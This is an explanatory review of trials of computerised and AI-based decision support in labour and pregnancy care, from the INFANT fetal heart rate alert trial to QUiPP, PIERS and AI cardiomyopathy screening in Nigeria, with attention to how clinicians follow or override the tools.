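Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, analysed trial results for 46,042 women and their 46,614 babies. The women were at least 35 weeks pregnant when recruited, and their clinicians thought they needed continuous monitoring. The researchers counted a baby as having a poor outcome if it died during labour or in its first 28 days, had a brain disturbance that required cooling treatment, or spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit after showing signs of compromise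 at birth. They did not count deaths from congenital abnormalities.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Babies analysed | 23,263 | 23,351 |
| Poor outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) |
| – Death | 7 | 6 |
| – Brain disturbance requiring cooling | 18 | 21 |
| – Neonatal unit stay with signs of compromise | 147 | 144 |
| Caesarean births | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Women whose baby had a blood test in labour | 10.3% | 9.5% |

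The adjusted risk ratio for a poor outcome was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). The results are compatible with effects ranging from an 18% reduction in the risk of a poor outcome to a 25% increase.

The trial is less informative about the worst outcomes. Neonatal unit stays made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes (85%). For brain disturbance requiring cooling, the risk ratio was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.46 to 1.61), so the alerts could have halved such cases or increased them by more than half. With only 13 deaths, the trial could not show whether the alerts saved lives.

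Other results gave little sign of a benefit. Among about 6,700 children whose parents returned usable questionnaires, the average developmental score at age two was 98.0 in the group with alerts and 97.2 in the group without. The trial's full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018), found no difference in total costs, even though the main analysis assumed that the software would be free. A public body funded the trial. Two authors held shares in K2 Medical Systems, which might have raised concerns about bias if the result had favoured the software.

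### From a red alert to a birth

After the trial, the researchers ran the software on the control group's traces to see when it would have raised alerts. The pattern of alerts was almost identical in the two groups. About 97% of women had at least one blue alert, 74% a yellow one and 11% a red one. Women with any alert had a median of nine per labour.

A red alert was a weak predictor of a poor outcome. In the group with alerts, 2,335 women had at least one red alert. Even if all 172 babies with poor outcomes had triggered one, the positive predictive value would have been only about 7%. The control group's traces give the same upper limit. Under the expected-cost rule described earlier, a risk of a few per cent easily justifies another test but may not justify an emergency caesarean.

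Many red alerts were also wrong. Philip Steer, an obstetrician and one of the trial's investigators, reviewed the last red alert in 473 readable traces from across the hospitals.

| Cause of the last red alert | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid concern about the baby | 276 | 58% |
| The mother's heart rate | 128 | 27% |
| Accelerations that the software misclassified | 36 | 8% |
| Other reasons | 33 | 7% |

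The mother's heart usually beats more slowly than the baby's, so if a sensor picks up her pulse instead, the baby's heart rate can appear to have fallen. A midwife can check this by feeling the mother's pulse. If it matches the rate on the monitor, the midwife has a specific fact that the software lacked and is right to disregard the alert.

The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups, but the intervals varied widely. A quarter of the babies were born within 13 minutes, and another quarter were born more than four hours after the alert. Some of the long intervals must have followed false alarms, and others may have followed real problems that staff resolved without delivering the baby. The median alone is therefore not evidence of a dangerous delay.

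The comparison between the groups is more useful, because if the alerts had made staff much quicker to deliver babies in trouble, the interval should have been shorter in the group that had them. Brocklehurst and colleagues found no such difference (hazard ratio 0.99, 99% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.06). False alarms would have diluted an effect, but probably not enough to hide a large one.

The alerts changed some decisions. Staff who could see them took blood from the baby's scalp to test for oxygen shortage in about eight more women per 1,000 (risk ratio 1.08, 99% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.16). Among women who had yellow alerts, the alerts were less frequent when staff could see them, at 0.35 an hour compared with 0.40. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to early alerts by reducing drugs that strengthen contractions, which would have prevented later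 alerts, but they have no direct evidence of this.

The researchers had also worried that midwives might rely on the software and leave women alone for longer. They counted how often staff signed the electronic record with a thumbprint, as a rough measure of how often someone was in the room. Staff signed 4.22 times an hour with alerts and 4.21 times without, which gives no sign of this form of over-reliance.

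### Failing to notice or failing to act

The trial began with the hypothesis that much poor care results from staff not recognising abnormal traces. Older research seemed to support this. In one study described in the protocol, staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise a severe abnormality. In another, of 64 births with poor outcomes, 14 traces had a significant abnormality that staff either did not notice or did not act on. The second finding supports the hypothesis less clearly, because alerts would help staff who had missed an abnormality but not necessarily staff who had noticed it but did not act.

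After the trial, panels made up of a senior obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the care of babies with a poor outcome and acidic cord blood. In 14 of 35 cases with alerts and 13 of 36 without, they judged that care was suboptimal and that better care might have prevented the outcome. Brocklehurst and colleagues concluded that failure to identify abnormal traces was not the main cause of poor care. In most of the potentially preventable cases, they wrote, staff seemed to have recognised the abnormality but then made the wrong decision about what to do.

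The comparison between the groups only weakly supports that conclusion. The proportions are 40% with alerts and 36% without, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 19 percentage points lower with alerts to 26 points higher. The panels also reviewed only babies with poor outcomes, so they would not have seen a baby whom staff rescued because of an alert.

A more serious problem is that the software may have misread many of the traces. In a follow-up study, *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018) examined 71 adverse cases from the trial, apparently the same ones. They considered the software's reading completely valid in only 24 (34%). In another 28, they rated it six or less on a scale from 0 to 10. The main reasons were that the software failed to detect decelerations (15 cases), reduced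 variability (seven) and excessively frequent contractions (five).

If the software often misread the traces of the babies who came to harm, the trial could not properly test whether better recognition would have helped them. It showed that this software did not improve outcomes, but left open whether accurate alerts would. The study's one-line summary is that improved recognition of abnormal traces is "insufficient to reduce the incidence of substandard care", but its results cast doubt on whether recognition had improved.

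The evidence that staff recognised problems and then mishandled them comes from the panels' reading of the case notes. The panels may well have been right, but they knew that each baby had come to harm, and a decision to wait can look worse in hindsight. Steer and colleagues found substandard care in 45 of the 71 cases (63%). The original report gave a figure of 27, probably because it included only substandard care that might have changed the outcome.

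Evidence from Italy also suggests that both kinds of failure matter. *The Italian Perinatal Surveillance System SPItOSS* classified the mistakes behind 15 avoidable deaths of babies around the time of birth. Among the mistakes made during labour, investigators found seven failures to act appropriately and only one failure to recognise a problem. But three of the seven involved a missing or poor-quality CTG, which would also have made a problem harder to recognise. Among the mistakes made before labour or on admission, they found 20 failures to recognise a problem.

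A hypothetical calculation shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart in a trial like INFANT. Suppose 100 babies would have a poor outcome without alerts.

| Step | Babies remaining |
|---|---|
| The trace becomes abnormal early enough for staff to act | 80 |
| The software flags the abnormality in 60% of these | 48 |
| Staff had not already noticed it in a third of these | 16 |
| Staff act in time in half of these | 8 |
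| Acting prevents the harm in half of these | 4 |

The alerts would prevent four poor outcomes in 100. If the software flagged every abnormal trace, they would prevent about seven. If staff always acted in time but the software stayed the same, they would prevent eight. With both improvements, they would prevent about 13. All of these effects are smaller than the 18% reduction at the edge of INFANT's confidence interval, so the trial's main result is compatible with either weakness or both. The calculation leaves out staff who had noticed the problem but hesitated, and an alert might have persuaded some of them to act.

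### Objections to the trial

Critics have mainly objected that the same staff cared for women in both groups, so a midwife who saw alerts during one labour could have become better at reading traces without them in the next. In a review, *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, Devoe (2025) calls the results questionable for this reason and adds that staff may have performed better because they knew they were in a trial. R. Keith, apparently the Robert Keith listed among the trial's authors, published a letter in *The Lancet* titled "The INFANT study-a flawed design foreseen".

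Brocklehurst and colleagues had anticipated the problem that staff might learn from the alerts. They argued that some clinicians are naturally poor at recognising patterns and so would learn little from the alerts and still need them. They also pointed out that staff behaved differently in the two groups, with more blood tests and fewer repeated yellow alerts when they could see the software's output.

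Those differences suggest that any learning was incomplete, but they were small. The argument about natural ability is less convincing, because the trial's protocol describes a hospital where compulsory CTG training reduced substandard care from 32% to 9% among babies born in poor condition. Partial learning could also have hidden a worthwhile effect. If the software prevented 30% of poor outcomes, and the control group got half of that benefit through what staff had learned, the trial would have measured a risk ratio of about 0.82, at the edge of its confidence interval.

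Another objection is that the software was old. O'Sullivan and colleagues noted in 2021 that it was built more than 20 years earlier. It was designed to read traces as people do, and they argue that software is more likely to help if it uses information that people cannot see. In a 2017 commentary with the same title as the trial, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, Frasch, Boylan and colleagues argue that current equipment also discards useful information when it records the baby's heartbeat. They recommend recording the heartbeat more precisely and monitoring the baby's brain activity. Two of the four authors have an interest in patents for such methods.

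The trial report limits its conclusion to the software tested and accepts that further development could help. Newer models look better on stored data. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a neural network trained on records from more than 35,000 patients. It identified 50% of babies with acidic blood or severe compromise, with a false alarm rate of 14%. In the same records, clinicians had intervened for 31% of the affected babies and 15% of the others. As with the referrals in Chile and Singapore, this comparison may be unfair to clinicians whose intervention prevented the outcome.

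Brocklehurst and colleagues themselves objected that the alerts did not account for how long the labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing or whether the baby had passed meconium, its first stool, which can be a sign of distress. A midwife can allow for these things when she sees an alert, but if the system uses the same thresholds for every labour, she has to do so each time.

Devoe favours the Fetal Reserve Index, a score he is helping to develop. It combines the trace with the frequency of contractions and risk factors in the mother, the baby and the labour. In an early study, it identified all 50 babies who later developed cerebral palsy, while the most severe category in the standard American classification identified 44% of them. The researchers had chosen the scores by judgement and applied them to past cases.

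In a later study, staff used the index to decide when to take steps to improve the baby's condition during labour. Emergency operative deliveries fell from 17.3% to 4.0% between two groups of 400 women. Researchers did not randomise the women, and all their babies had normal outcomes, so the study can't show whether avoiding those deliveries was safe.

### Trials of fetal ECG analysis and other alerts

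An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. One part of a baby's ECG, the ST segment, can change shape when the heart muscle is short of oxygen. A system called STAN analyses this segment during labour and adds the result to the CTG. European studies suggested that STAN reduced metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by lack of oxygen. But Devoe reports that a large American trial found no difference in babies' outcomes whether staff could see the ST analysis or it was hidden from them. An earlier American trial with the same design tested sensors that measure the baby's blood oxygen and also found no difference.

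Hiding the result from staff in one group is useful because both groups have the same equipment and differ only in what staff can see. INFANT did something similar when it later ran the software on the control group's traces.

Researchers have also tested alerts that combine computerised CTG with fetal ECG. *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis* is the protocol for a trial comparing real-time alerts with existing monitoring. According to the protocol, fetal ECG analysis had increased the potential to prevent harm, but reading the CTG remained its main weakness. Brocklehurst and colleagues cite what are probably this trial's results, from 7,730 women in the UK, although O'Sullivan and colleagues give the number as 7,320. The alerts did not significantly reduce acidosis.

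| System | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| INFANT | Randomised, alerts or no alerts | No difference in poor outcomes |
| STAN (American trial) | Randomised, ST analysis visible or hidden | No difference in babies' outcomes |
| Omniview-SisPorto | Randomised, alerts or existing monitoring | No significant difference in acidosis |
| Quantitative CTG | Randomised, 720 women | Lower risk of every outcome measured |
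| Omniview-SisPorto with STAN | One Portuguese hospital over 14 years | Fewer brain injuries and caesareans |

The two favourable results in the table come from the weaker studies. Quantitative CTG scores the trace from 0 to 18, based partly on tiny fluctuations in the heart rate that are hard to see by eye. It may be a better method, but O'Sullivan and colleagues say a larger trial needs to confirm the result. At INFANT's rate, a trial of 720 women would include only about five poor outcomes.

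The Portuguese results are harder to interpret because they come from one hospital over 14 years. Staff, training and treatments can all change in that time, and any of these changes could have reduced brain injuries or caesareans. Devoe says that no large randomised trial has tested Omniview-SisPorto, but O’Sullivan and colleagues describe one that found no significant reduction in acidosis or interventions.

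The Portuguese results and the trial may also conflict because, when a whole hospital adopts a system, all of its staff can learn from it and change how they work together. A trial that assigns individual women to alerts or no alerts, as INFANT did, would miss any part of this benefit that reached both groups. Researchers could address both problems by introducing the system at different hospitals in a random order. Staff using the system would then have less chance to influence the comparison group, and researchers could track other changes at the hospitals still waiting for it.

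### Matching nurses' readings

The medical equipment maker GE HealthCare has developed a newer algorithm that labels the features of a CTG. Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, compared it with ten experienced nurses. Five of the paper's six authors work for GE HealthCare, and the sixth works for a consultancy that GE HealthCare supported for the study.

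The researchers used 800 half-hour traces from five American hospitals. The algorithm and one of the nurses labelled each trace. A panel of three specially certified nurses, who did not know which labels came from the algorithm, then accepted either set of labels, both or neither. The researchers decided in advance to call the algorithm non-inferior on a feature if its acceptance rate was unlikely to be 15 or more percentage points below the nurses'.

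| Feature | Nurses' labels accepted | Algorithm's labels accepted | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline heart rate | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |
| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
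| Frequency of contractions | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Duration of contractions | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |

The algorithm met the standard on six of the seven features and failed on the duration of contractions. When the researchers later allowed a tolerance of 20 seconds, the gap on that feature shrank to 13.8 points, but the upper end of its confidence interval was still above 15.

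The algorithm could count as "non-inferior" on a feature here even if it was significantly worse than the nurses, because the margin was 15 points. The nurses were significantly better on five of the seven features, where the whole confidence interval is above zero. Those five include four of the six features on which the algorithm passed. Pardasani and colleagues acknowledge that such a margin could hide small but clinically important differences.

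The most worrying result is that the algorithm missed decelerations more often than the nurses did. Judged against the panel's decisions, it missed 26% of the traces that contained decelerations, compared with the nurses' 9%. Missed decelerations were also the most common serious error that Steer and colleagues found in the INFANT software's readings of adverse cases.

Nurses' readings are an unreliable benchmark, because the panel accepted fewer than half of their labels for the frequency and duration of contractions. An algorithm that copied the nurses perfectly would copy those mistakes too. Nobody caring for a woman in labour saw the algorithm's output during the study, so it could not measure whether staff would notice problems sooner, make better decisions or deliver healthier babies. The INFANT software had matched expert obstetricians on stored records before its trial, but in the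 trial it made no measurable difference to babies' outcomes. Pardasani and colleagues say that prospective studies of newborn outcomes are needed to find out whether their algorithm would do better.

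## Risk scores tied to a recommended action

The INFANT software warned staff about a heart trace but left them to decide what to do. Other obstetric tools attach a specific recommendation to a score, such as admitting the woman, giving her a drug or delaying the birth. That makes an override easy to define, because staff either take the recommended action or they don't. However, the published figures mostly show how often staff calculated a score rather than how often they followed the recommendation.

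Most of these tools use regression formulas rather than machine learning in the usual sense. The formulas take a short list of facts chosen by researchers, give each a fixed weight and add up the results. A midwife can usually see which facts raised the score. The exception is software in Nigeria that screens recordings from a digital stethoscope or an ECG for heart disease, using patterns learned from earlier recordings.

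### Admission for threatened preterm labour

A woman who has contractions at 28 weeks probably isn't about to give birth. In the main trial described below, only 3.5% of women gave birth within a week. Doctors who admit everyone just in case give most of them drugs they don't need and move many to hospitals with intensive care for newborns. Watson, Carlisle and colleagues (2019) point out in *EQUIPTT*, the trial's protocol, that these transfers fill cots that other babies need. Those babies may then have to travel after birth, which is more dangerous than travelling in the womb.

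QUiPP is a free app that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth early. The doctor or midwife enters how many weeks pregnant she is and whether she has had a premature birth or late miscarriage before. They also enter her level of fetal fibronectin (a protein in vaginal fluid that tends to rise before labour), the length of her cervix on ultrasound, or both. The app shows her percentage risk of giving birth within one, two and four weeks, and before 30, 34 and 37 weeks of pregnancy.

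Watson, Carlisle and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the use of the QUiPP app*, tested the app in 13 maternity units in southern and eastern England between March 2018 and February 2019. Their own group had developed it. They randomised whole hospitals so that all the staff in a unit worked in the same way. Six hospitals adopted the app, with guidance to admit a woman, give her steroids or transfer her if her risk of giving birth within seven days was above 5%. The other seven continued as before. The 5% threshold came from earlier studies and a survey of experts, who regarded it as the lowest risk that warranted intervention.

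The trial included 1,872 women between 23 and 35 weeks pregnant. The researchers counted an admission as unnecessary if the woman did not give birth within a week, and a decision to send her home as wrong if she did.

| | App hospitals | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Any unnecessary management | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| – Unnecessary admission | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| – Sent home, then gave birth within a week | 0.4% | 0.5% |
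| – Unnecessary transfer, attempted or completed | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Women giving birth before 36 weeks who had well-timed steroids | 27.6% | 20.5% |

The app made no measurable difference to unnecessary management (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.42). Steroids, which help a premature baby's lungs to mature, count as well timed if the woman has at least one dose between one and seven days before the birth. They were well timed for 24 of 87 women (28%) at the app hospitals and 24 of 117 (21%) at the others. This difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

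Watson and colleagues had expected the app to cut unnecessary admissions from 25% to 10%, but the control hospitals were already at 10.8%, so there was little left to cut. National guidance at the time recommended treating women below 30 weeks without testing them, but most control hospitals used the fibronectin test anyway. The two most research-active hospitals in the trial happened to be in the control group. Some control staff may also have used the app, since anyone could download it.

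The fibronectin level alone also predicted birth within seven days about as well as the QUiPP score did, with an AUC of 0.902 compared with 0.898. A doctor at a control hospital could therefore rank women by risk from the test result as well as a colleague with the app could. The app added a percentage that the colleague could compare with a threshold. Few women had a cervical length measurement, which might have improved the app's predictions.

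Watson and colleagues conclude that the app would safely improve on the treat-everyone approach in the national guidance. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly, because no hospital was assigned to treat everyone.

### What strict adherence to QUiPP would have done

At the app hospitals, 192 women (27%) did not have a QUiPP risk calculated at every visit. The trial report does not state how often staff acted on a score when they had one, so the published results do not show how many women they admitted with a risk below 5% or sent home with a risk above it.

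The researchers instead calculated what would have happened if staff had always followed the 5% rule at app-hospital visits with an available score. They compared this with the care women actually received at control hospitals. These are the figures per 1,000 visits.

| | Actual care at control hospitals | 5% rule followed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary admissions | 95 | 67 |
| Sent home, then gave birth within a week | 4 | 7 |

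The total error rate, counting both kinds of mistake, would have been 7.4% under the rule and 9.9% under usual care, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to detect a fall of 15 percentage points. Even perfect adherence would have produced a fall of only about 2.5 points, so clinicians' failure to use the app can explain only part of the disappointing result.

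The calculation also gives the two mistakes equal weight, whereas a 5% threshold implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless admission. Strict adherence would have avoided about 28 needless admissions per 1,000 visits and added about three missed cases, which at that ratio are as bad as about 60 needless admissions. On these figures, following the app every time would have done more harm than good. However, the missed-case figures come from only four women under the rule and five under usual care, so the true result could well be the opposite. They are still a reason to be careful with the claim that closer adherence would have improved care.

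Clinicians' overrides may have prevented some of these errors. Watson and colleagues report that six women gave birth within a week after a score below 5%. Staff had relied more on symptoms or their own judgement than on the score, as the trial's guidance allowed, and the women received the treatment they needed in time. A group of women at 1% or 2% risk will include a few who give birth that soon, so these six births are not evidence that the app was badly calibrated.

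They also don't show that overriding low scores was a good policy overall. Its downside is that staff also admitted women with low scores who then stayed pregnant. About 10.7% of women at the app hospitals had an unnecessary admission, while following the app's rule would have led to one at 6.7% of visits. The two figures count slightly different things, but the gap suggests that staff admitted a fair number of women who would have gone home under the rule. Some of these women had other problems that justified admission, and others had no score.

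### The Tommy's tool and its one-way override

The Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool covers much more of the pregnancy. It is a website that combines published risk algorithms with fixed rules, developed by a centre led by the UK's professional colleges for obstetricians and midwives. Every woman is assessed for her risk of premature birth and of placental dysfunction, in which the placenta does not supply the baby properly. Other assessments are for women who have symptoms of preterm labour, notice a change in the baby's movements, or are at raised placental risk and need to decide when to give birth. Each result comes with a care plan, which may include aspirin, extra growth scans or a referral to a specialist.

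*Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Carter, Anumba and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's introduction in the UK. Four maternity services planned to adopt it, and three did. At first, women had to register themselves before their first appointment, and many arrived without having heard of the tool. In July 2022, the developers allowed staff to register women.

| Maternity service | Registered, October 2021 to June 2022 | Registered, July 2022 to May 2023 |
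|---|---|---|
| A | 71.2% | 90.0% |
| B | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| C | Not yet launched | 86.8% |

By the end of the study, 21,132 women had registered, and all those eligible had completed the first two assessments. Women expecting more than one baby were not eligible, which accounts for some of the 10% who did not complete them. Carter and colleagues put use of the assessment for symptoms of preterm labour at 1.1%. They had no data on how many women had such symptoms, but they think it very likely that staff used the assessment less often than expected. They suggest that fibronectin tests were in short supply, or that staff preferred QUiPP because they already knew it.

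The tool sorted women into risk groups of about the expected size. In May 2023, it put 7.9% of women at high risk of placental dysfunction and 16.5% at moderate risk, compared with the 8% and 16% that its developers had forecast. This match was useful for planning clinics, but it doesn't show whether the tool flagged the women who were actually at higher risk.

Carter and colleagues could not establish how often staff followed the care plans. They had planned to use a short form that staff filled in after each birth, but hospitals completed it for only 12.1% of registered pregnancies because staff had already entered the same facts into another system. The completed forms would also make the care look worse than it was, because the team had asked hospitals to prioritize women with bad outcomes. The women could not reliably supply the missing information, since 42.2% of those surveyed either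 could not remember their result for premature birth or did not know that they had been assessed.

Of the professionals who answered the question, 26 of 73 (36%) had been concerned about a risk result at least once, and 18 of 72 (25%) about a recommended care plan. These figures count people who had ever been concerned, so they don't measure how often staff had concerns or whether they departed from the plan.

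The tool's instructions allow staff who doubt its recommendation to add care to the plan but never to remove any. For example, a midwife can refer a woman rated low-risk, but she can't cancel the extra scans of a woman rated high-risk. This protects women from the most dangerous kind of override, in which a clinician wrongly dismisses a warning. It also means that clinicians can correct the tool's misses but not its false alarms, so their overrides can only increase the workload.

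The rule suits cheap and fairly harmless actions, such as an extra scan, better than burdensome ones. It is also awkward when the clinician has a good reason to disagree. If a high result came from a blood pressure reading taken with the wrong cuff, it is sensible to correct the reading and rerun the assessment, which would change the recommendation without an override.

Despite the one-way rule, growth scans in service A fell from about 2 per pregnancy to about 1.6 by January 2023, after rising at first. In service B, scans fell by 8% over a year. The services probably sent more women for scans under the old checklists than under the new algorithm. Neither service had a comparison group, and both were recovering from the pandemic, so other changes could also have contributed.

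Better evidence should come from PARTNER, a planned trial that will randomise hospitals to use the tool or continue as usual. Carter and colleagues intend to use hospital records this time to check whether staff followed the care plans. They cite as a warning an earlier UK trial, DESiGN, which tested a programme for detecting small babies and found no benefit, possibly because some hospitals applied it poorly and control hospitals had begun doing similar things. Control hospitals in EQUIPTT had also begun doing similar things.

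### Pre-eclampsia scores in Brazil

PIERS (Pre-eclampsia Integrated Estimate of Risk) is a family of models that estimate how likely a woman with pre-eclampsia or high blood pressure is to develop serious complications. The fullPIERS model is for hospitals, and miniPIERS needs only what a health worker can measure without a laboratory.

Delivery is the only cure for pre-eclampsia, so a worried obstetrician may deliver a baby weeks early when the mother could safely have stayed pregnant. Pre-eclampsia accounts for 18% of premature births in Brazil, according to the protocol of *PREPARE*, a trial conducted there. In the trial, researchers recommended that doctors defer delivery if a woman's fullPIERS risk was below 10% and her sFlt-1/PlGF ratio was 38 or less. That ratio compares two proteins in the blood and rises when the placenta is working poorly. Staff repeated the blood test once and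 recalculated fullPIERS twice a week, so a woman could lose her low-risk status if her condition worsened.

Deferring to the score is dangerous here when it leads an obstetrician to do too little. If the obstetrician accepts a low score and waits while the woman deteriorates, the woman could have a seizure or the baby could die. If the obstetrician overrides the score and delivers, the baby may spend weeks in intensive care unnecessarily. Requiring both results to be low makes false reassurance less likely, but it also means recommending a delay for fewer women.

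Seven hospitals switched to the new system at randomly chosen times between 2017 and 2019, so researchers could compare care before and after the switch while allowing for general trends. *PREPARE*, the trial report, covers 1,250 women, of whom 646 joined after their hospital had switched. Of those 646, 42 (6.5%) never had the risk assessment, 23 because of a problem with the mother or baby at the first assessment and 19 because the blood test was not available. Two hospitals also started late because they could not get the machines and chemicals.

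The 6.5% figure is much lower than the 27% of women in EQUIPTT who lacked a score for at least one visit, although PREPARE took place in large specialist centres. Both figures measure only whether a score was available. An obstetrician could receive a low-risk result, distrust it and deliver the baby that day, and the woman would still count as assessed. PREPARE's hospitals also received training in international guidelines as well as the scores, so any change in premature births could come from either.

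### Pre-eclampsia scores in women's homes

The CLIP trials brought miniPIERS to villages and towns in India, Pakistan and Mozambique. Community health workers visited pregnant women at home and used an app called PIERS on the Move. *Implementation of the PIERS on the Move mHealth Application* describes how the workers in Mozambique learned to measure blood pressure, test urine for protein and check blood oxygen with a sensor attached to a phone. They also entered the woman's symptoms.

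According to *Community Health Worker Evaluation of Implementing an mHealth Application*, the app could recommend a blood pressure tablet, an injection of magnesium sulphate to prevent seizures, and transport to hospital within either four or 24 hours, depending on the calculated risk. The two deadlines match the burden of the action to the level of risk. The longer one lets a woman at moderate risk wait until morning, which spares a poor family the difficulty of finding a car at midnight.

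*Causes and circumstances of maternal death* reports that 69,330 women enrolled in the trials across 44 areas, half of which received the programme, and that researchers followed 89% of the pregnancies to the end. The main outcome combined death and severe illness in mothers and babies. Health workers aimed to visit at least every four weeks before the birth and three times in the two weeks after it.

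The trials tested more than a score, however. The programme also included meetings to help communities overcome barriers to care, and it gave health workers drugs they could not previously offer. *Pregnancy Outcomes and Blood Pressure Visit-to-Visit Variability and Level* describes the programme's purpose as reducing delays in triage, transport and treatment. Usual care in the control areas was supposed to include blood pressure and urine checks at antenatal visits. A difference between the areas could therefore reflect the visits, the drugs, the meetings or the app, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

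Adherence is also harder to define when the patient is at home than in an English maternity unit, where the person who reads the score can usually arrange the bed. Suppose the app recommends transport for 100 women. The health workers pass on the recommendation to 90 of them, and 60 of those reach hospital in time. Adherence is 90% if it means that the health workers followed the app, but 60% if it means that the women reached hospital in time. The other 30 women who received the recommendation may have had no money, no vehicle or no permission from their families. Training the health workers to trust the app would not help them.

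### Drugs to prevent haemorrhage after birth

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville are testing a score that predicts postpartum haemorrhage, or dangerous bleeding after birth, without anyone having to enter data. American hospitals already have to assess this risk, and most use checklists that label a woman low, medium or high risk. According to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial to Predict Postpartum Hemorrhage*, the new model is a logistic regression that uses 21 factors from the woman's electronic record. It recalculates her risk as new information arrives during labour.

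The trial aims to randomise 10,000 women. Clinicians use the usual checklist for both groups, but for the intervention group they also see the model's risk percentage. If the risk reaches 3%, an advisory appears when they open the woman's record. It recommends that they consider preventive treatment, including tranexamic acid, which helps blood clots to last, and extra drugs that make the womb contract. They are free to ignore it. The control group's checklist recommends the same treatments for high-risk women but, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry, does not link them to an alert for the doctor.

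A threshold of 3% implies that failing to treat a woman who goes on to bleed is about 32 times as bad as treating one who would not have bled. That seems reasonable if the drugs are as safe as the hospital believes. At this threshold, most advisories will be for women who would not have had a haemorrhage, since a woman just above it has a 97% chance of avoiding one. Clinicians who expect an advisory to mean that bleeding is likely may soon start to dismiss the advisories.

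The main outcome gives each woman a score from 1 to 7 according to the worst thing that happened to her. She scores 1 if she lost less than a litre of blood, 2 if more, 4 if she needed a transfusion, 6 if she lost her womb and 7 if she died. This scale uses more information than a count of haemorrhages. But most women will score 1 or 2, so a difference between the groups would mainly reflect how many lost more than a litre.

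The registry lists more than 30 other outcomes, from sepsis to the baby's condition at birth, but not the number of advisories that clinicians dismissed. The closest is the number of women who received medication to prevent bleeding. If more women in the advisory group get it, the advisory probably changed some decisions, but the total would not show which ones. If 500 women in the advisory group get the drugs and 400 in the control group do, the extra 100 could all be women whom the model flagged, or some could be women below the threshold whose doctors had become more cautious in general. Hospitals also routinely give a drug to contract the womb after birth, so the count will be of little use unless the researchers exclude that drug.

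The hospital's computer system could probably supply the missing information, since it has to record when an advisory appears and which drugs staff order afterwards. The researchers may analyse this even though they did not list it as an outcome. BiotechHunter lists planned completion dates of July 2026 for the main data collection and July 2027 for the whole study. TrialX's listing of 15 May 2026 still showed the trial as recruiting, and no results had appeared by early October.

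Like INFANT, the trial randomises women who share doctors and nurses, so staff who learn from the advisory may also start giving tranexamic acid to similar women in the control group.

### Screening for heart disease in Nigeria

Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart muscle late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, are easy to mistake for those of a normal pregnancy. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments* reports that Nigeria has the highest known rate of the disease, that doctors there often diagnose it late, and that about half of the women die after diagnosis.

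In a randomised trial called SPEC-AI Nigeria, researchers used AI to screen pregnant women and new mothers for a weak heart. The software looks for signs of it in recordings from a digital stethoscope and, separately, in an ordinary ECG. It is the only tool here whose score a clinician cannot work out from the inputs, because doctors don't learn to read the patterns it uses. But she can check the result with an ultrasound scan, which measures the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. This settles most disagreements, so deferring to a false alarm leads to one unnecessary scan.

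The trial defined cardiomyopathy as an ejection fraction below 50%. AI-guided screening with the stethoscope found it in 4.1% of women, compared with 2.0% under usual care, so staff had to screen 47 women to find one extra case. With the ordinary ECG, it found cardiomyopathy in 3.4%, and the difference from usual care was not statistically significant.

The stethoscope result and the death rate do not show that screening 1,000 women would save about ten lives. The death rate of one in two applies to women whom doctors diagnosed in the ordinary way, often because they were already very ill. Screening also finds women with mildly weak hearts and no symptoms, some of whom would have recovered without anyone noticing. An extra diagnosis saves a life only if the woman is in real danger, gets to a clinic that can treat her, can afford the drugs and responds to them. The trial was designed to measure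 detection, and its main result does not show how often these conditions are met.

How well the software detects weak hearts also depends on where it is used. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two commercial versions of the ECG software on 1,820 women at 11 sites in Nigeria, Pakistan, Israel and the United States. The improved version ranked women well in every region, but its sensitivity varied between sites, so a negative result is more reassuring at some hospitals than at others. A doctor whose patient is breathless should order the heart scan whatever the software shows.

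### Use of the score and adherence to its advice

The three tools with a formal recommendation and the clearest accounts of what researchers measured compare as follows.

| Tool | Availability of the score | Adherence to the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| QUiPP | 73% of women had a score at every visit | Not reported |
| Tommy's tool | 87% to 91% of women registered, after staff could do it for them | Could not be evaluated |
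| Vanderbilt haemorrhage model | Calculated automatically for the advisory group | Not a listed outcome |

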